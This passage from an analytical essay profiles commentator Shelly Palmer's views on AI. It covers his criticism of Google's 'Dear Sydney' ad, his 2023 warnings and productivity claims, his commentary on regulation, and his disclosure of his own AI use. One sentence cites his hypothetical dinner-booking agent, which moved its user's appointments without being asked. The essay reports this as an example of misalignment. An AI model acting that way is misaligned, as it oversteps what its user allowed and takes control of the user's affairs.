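Palmer's main objection was that the father was teaching the girl to rely on AI for a "critical human skill" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Google’s Olympics ad was designed to be uplifting*). In *I Can't Believe 'Dear Sydney' is Still in Heavy Rotation*, an email from the day after the essay, he said the father should instead have coached her to express herself honestly, then helped her use her own words.

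A parent who helps with a letter usually asks questions, such as what the child admires about this athlete, and the child works out what she thinks by answering. She skips that step if Gemini writes the letter. The commercial promotes a habit, and a child who handled every letter this way would miss a lot of practice. A single letter won't stop anyone from learning to write, and parents were composing their children's thank-you notes long before chatbots. Google's defense that Gemini can provide a "starting point" or an early draft is weak, because writers decide what to say in the first draft.

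Palmer also worried that as more people relied on AI for their content, it was "easy to imagine" an erosion of "the richness of human language and culture". This is plausible, because if 2,000 fans give the same chatbot similar instructions, they will get letters with a similar structure and many of the same phrases. But each letter may be better than the fan would have written alone, so families have little reason to stop using the chatbot.

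This second argument is awkward for Palmer because it also applies to marketing copy, which companies produce in far greater quantities than children produce fan letters. Four months later he advised readers that AI-generated content is as good as human content if the audience can't tell or doesn't care. McLaughlin-Levrone might not have been able to tell either. Palmer could reply that a fan letter matters to her because a child wrote it, while nobody expects that of a product description. That is a fair reply about the girl's letter, but it doesn't answer the concern about language, since a thousand product descriptions from one chatbot will sound alike whatever their readers expected.

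Google's sentimental advertising angered Palmer before he became interested in generative AI. In 2020 he wrote an angry post about the company's Super Bowl commercial, in which a widower asks Google Assistant to remember details about his late wife. But he has never objected to the technology itself. He sent the follow-up email about "Dear Sydney" from an airport terminal, on his way to lead an AI workshop for a sports company in Atlanta.

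### Did Palmer start the outrage?

MediaPost wrote that the outrage "started with" Palmer's post, and he was certainly early. *Google scraps its Olympic Gemini ad after viewers revolt* (Webster, 2024) shows that Palmer repeated his complaint on X on July 29, in the same words as the follow-up email. That puts the essay on Sunday, July 28, about two days after the commercial first aired. Alexandra Petri, a humor columnist at The Washington Post, shared her attack on the commercial on July 31. By August 2, Google had dropped it from its Olympics rotation "given the feedback", but left the video on YouTube with comments turned off.

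Palmer criticised the commercial early, but that doesn't mean he caused the backlash. Millions of people watched the Olympics that weekend, and they could dislike the commercial without having heard of him. Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted a Reddit user who called the idea "just plain dumb" on a forum for people who hate commercials. Petri wrote that she wanted to throw a sledgehammer into the television every time she saw the commercial, so she seems to have been reacting to the commercial itself. MediaPost's order of events also isn't entirely reliable. It presents Palmer's line about the father failing to encourage his daughter as coming from a later interview, but Fortune had already quoted the line from his blog post.

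Palmer probably helped the story spread by giving reporters a critic to quote. Both of Fortune's articles quoted him and described him as a media professor at Syracuse, but neither mentioned that he also advises companies on AI. Google never said whose feedback had changed its mind.

The best evidence about ordinary viewers comes from System1, a company that tests advertisements by measuring the emotions of a panel of the public. It gave "Dear Sydney" 4.4 out of a maximum of 5.9, a score that predicts strong long-term growth for a brand. Fortune reported the score as a counterweight to the critics. But System1's *Google's Controversial AI Ad* (2024) shows that viewers reacted less well to the AI than to the story. They grew steadily happier during the first half, which is about the father and daughter, and their happiness peaked just before Gemini came up. Anger and sadness then began to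 appear. System1 concluded that people liked the commercial despite the AI.

The high score is therefore compatible with Palmer's criticism. Google could also truthfully say that the commercial had "tested well", since an overall score doesn't show which half people enjoyed. System1 compared it with an Adobe commercial in which a little girl designs a birthday invitation with Photoshop's AI tools. The Adobe commercial scored five stars and caused no scandal. The two commercials differ in other ways, and System1 has a commercial interest in promoting its tests, but Adobe's girl makes the invitation herself, which is close to what Palmer wanted from the father.

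### Terror and productivity in 2023

A year before "Dear Sydney", Palmer was both frightened of AI and recommending it to everyone. In June 2023, Feldman interviewed him for *The thrilling and terrifying power of AI*, an article in the trade publication InsuranceNewsNet. Palmer said that "anybody with half a brain should be scared out of their wits", and that businesses that were bad at AI would "perish". He compared going to work every day to the first 15 seconds of a parachute jump he had made with an Army team.

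He also said that he could train everyone in a company to use ChatGPT in about 45 minutes, and that each of them would become 5% to 25% more productive. He cited no study for this, and he earns money from AI training. His own example gives a rough check. He said that combining three badly matched spreadsheets takes 20 minutes by hand and 10 seconds with AI. For someone who works 40 hours a week, a 5% gain in productivity means saving almost two hours, which would take about six such jobs a week. A 25% gain means saving eight hours, or about 24 jobs. An office administrator might have that many, but an insurance agent who spends most of the week talking to clients wouldn't.

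Checking the results also takes time, and Palmer wanted a lot of checking. He told Feldman that people normally trust one another until given a reason not to, and that a chatbot's human manner tricks them into trusting a machine the same way. He said they should "default to distrust" instead, a phrase he also used as the title of a post. In practice this meant assuming that "100% of what you're reading is nonsense". An agent who followed this advice would check the combined spreadsheet for lost or scrambled rows, and if that took ten minutes, half the time saved would be gone.

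His next piece of advice was weaker: "if anything feels like nonsense, you ask about it." Many hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, feel sensible. Palmer gave better advice in the same interview when he suggested using AI on subjects the user already knows well. An experienced agent may notice that a summary has left out an exclusion in a policy, while a trainee may not.

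He had learned more about the technology by then. In December 2022 he did not correct ChatGPT's false statement that it was learning from every interaction, but he later told Feldman that the models "don't learn from you" and have no memory of their own. He also told readers to opt out of letting the company look at their data.

In an interview around May 2023, Palmer predicted "a catastrophic AI event sometime in the next 12 months", perhaps a stock market crash or an airliner forced down by misinformation, that would end up before Congress. Nothing like that happened. The nearest thing was probably a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which made US stocks dip for a few minutes that May.

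That same June, he argued in *AI: The Unseen Threat & The AGI Smoke Screen*, an essay that the New Zealand site Scoop republished, that talk of superintelligent machines wiping out humanity was misleading the public and distracting it from the harm that existing AI could already do with people's data. This doesn't contradict his prediction, since crashing a stock market doesn't require superintelligence. But he objected to a "high-stakes narrative" from technology leaders while telling insurance agents that "we're literally standing knee-deep in gasoline". He also assumed that worry about one danger takes attention away from another, which may not be true. People who start reading about AI because they fear extinction may go on to read about data privacy.

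He had spoken directly about AI safety that April, in an online seminar titled "The Intractable Problem of Alignment in AI". Alignment means getting an AI system's behavior to match what its user wants and what people value. IMMAA (2024), a recap by an association of media-management scholars, describes a talk that was mostly about productivity and then turned to biased training data, deepfakes and the need for regulation. Those are real problems, but the recap doesn't explain why alignment would be intractable. It appeared 11 months after the seminar, so it may have left an explanation out.

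Palmer later gave a good example of misalignment, though he didn't call it that. His imaginary dinner-booking agent moved its user's appointments without being asked.

### Regulation as a business problem

Palmer's warnings in the newsletter tend to follow the news. He wrote "The Dual Realities of AI" after OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. "A Future We Won't Recognize" responded to a deepfake video of Vice President Kamala Harris that Elon Musk had shared in July 2024. Musk called it a parody, but Palmer thought viewers needed some sophistication to see that. He worried most that people with very little technical skill could now make thousands of such videos.

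Palmer added that there was "no way this gets regulated or stopped". He wouldn't print his reason but offered to explain it by private email to anyone who asked, so most readers couldn't judge his argument. He was soon proved wrong about regulation, though he was closer to the truth in predicting that nobody would stop election deepfakes. California passed laws against them that September, but a federal judge blocked one of the laws within weeks.

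A year later, Palmer was treating regulation mainly as a burden. *Senate strips AI regulation ban from the big tax bill* reported that the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 against a measure to keep states from regulating AI for ten years. The measure would have shut states that regulated AI out of a new $500 million fund. Palmer explained that Senator Marsha Blackburn had backed out of a compromise because she thought it did too little to protect vulnerable people. But he concluded that AI developers now faced a "patchwork compliance nightmare", though a parent worried about what a chatbot might tell a teenager could have welcomed the vote.

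Later that month, Palmer told subscribers in *America's AI Action Plan* that the Trump administration had abandoned its predecessor's "safety-first approach". His short note doesn't say whether he regretted the change. He expected AI policy to increasingly affect trade and export controls, and he was right to point this out to executives, since the government used export controls to take Claude Fable 5 offline 11 months later.

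According to IMMAA, Palmer called for robust regulation in 2023. He may have changed his mind since, or he may have been speaking to scholars then and to businesspeople in the newsletter.

The newsletter gives much less room to risk and policy than to business use. None of the five AI items in the March 2025 roundup was about safety or law, although one issue is a small sample. Palmer seems to think others cover these subjects enough. In a 2024 email, *Intelligence Decoupled from Humanity*, Palmer complained of "lots of talk" about regulation, privacy, safety and ethics, and not much about how AI would change the way people spend their day.

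The subject came up again in September 2026, when Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that efforts to prevent harm needed time to catch up with what the models could do. Palmer replied with a post that had the words "Sales Pitch" in its title, which recalls his 2023 essay about the smoke screen. His suspicion has some merit, because a warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power, but the seller can still be right about the danger. If a frightening warning from someone with a product to sell counts as a sales pitch, Palmer also made one when he told insurance agents to be scared out of their wits and said he could train their whole staff in 45 minutes.

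### What "assistance" covers

The "Dear Sydney" essay also led readers to ask how Palmer wrote his own work. It attacked an AI-written letter but ended with his standard author's note, which included the line "This work was created with the assistance of various generative AI models." A number of people emailed him about the irony.

Palmer seems to have added the line about AI to his author's note during 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT. The note under his top-ten list for 2022 covers sponsorship and payment but doesn't mention AI, while the one under the 2023 list does. Unlike his biography, the note evidently isn't updated on old posts, or the 2022 list would have the AI line too.

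Palmer answered the emails in a postscript a couple of days after the essay. He said he used AI for preliminary research, proofreading and images, as a thesaurus, a dictionary and "a bit of a grammarian", and for any other task he thought it would do faster than his other tools. He called generative AI "a skills amplifier, not a skills democratizer", meaning that it helps people who already know their subject and can tell it exactly what to do. He said he "would never even consider" asking AI to write something and then calling it his own.

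These statements are consistent if Palmer writes the sentences and AI helps with the work around them. A journalist who uses a researcher and a copy editor is still the author of the article. But his last category, any task that AI does faster, has no obvious limit and could include drafting paragraphs. Suppose he writes one 600-word post himself and accepts ten small corrections from a chatbot, then has the chatbot draft another from six bullet points and rewrites half of it. He could honestly put the same author's note under both. He didn't say how much rewriting makes a text his own, so it's unclear whether the second post would break his promise.

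The letter in "Dear Sydney" was a problem because it was supposed to come from the daughter. Palmer's idea of an amplifier doesn't explain this either, since the father says he is good with words and so could have judged Gemini's draft as competently as Palmer judges his. Expecting the words to come from the person they are attributed to would give Palmer a clearer standard for his own work: AI can help with the facts and the spelling, but an opinion under his name should be his, in his words.

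Palmer also has not always treated AI as a tool for people who already have the skill. His 2025 guide to building agents was for readers who had never programmed, which seems close to democratizing a skill.

Nothing in the text of his email on the Senate vote can settle whether Palmer used AI to write it. The email begins with three paragraphs of plain summary, with no jokes and no first person, and Palmer gives his own reading of the vote only in the fourth. ChatGPT could already imitate that kind of summary fairly well in 2022, but Palmer may have written every word himself.

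Some readers don't see the disclosure. Palmer complained in the postscript that sites that repost his articles often remove his byline but keep the author's note. SaskToday's copies of the two emails from July 2025, by contrast, include his name and a full biography but no statement about AI.

What the AI did matters to readers because the risk of error depends on it. If it only checked the spelling, they can rely on Palmer for the facts as much as before, but if it did the research, they may want to check names and numbers before repeating them. Palmer's wrong name for MCP, "Management Control Protocol", could have come from him or from a chatbot, and he didn't catch it before publishing.

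A few words specific to each post would help. Palmer has already done this in the postscript, where he mentioned that he hadn't used AI for the images in the "Dear Sydney" essay.
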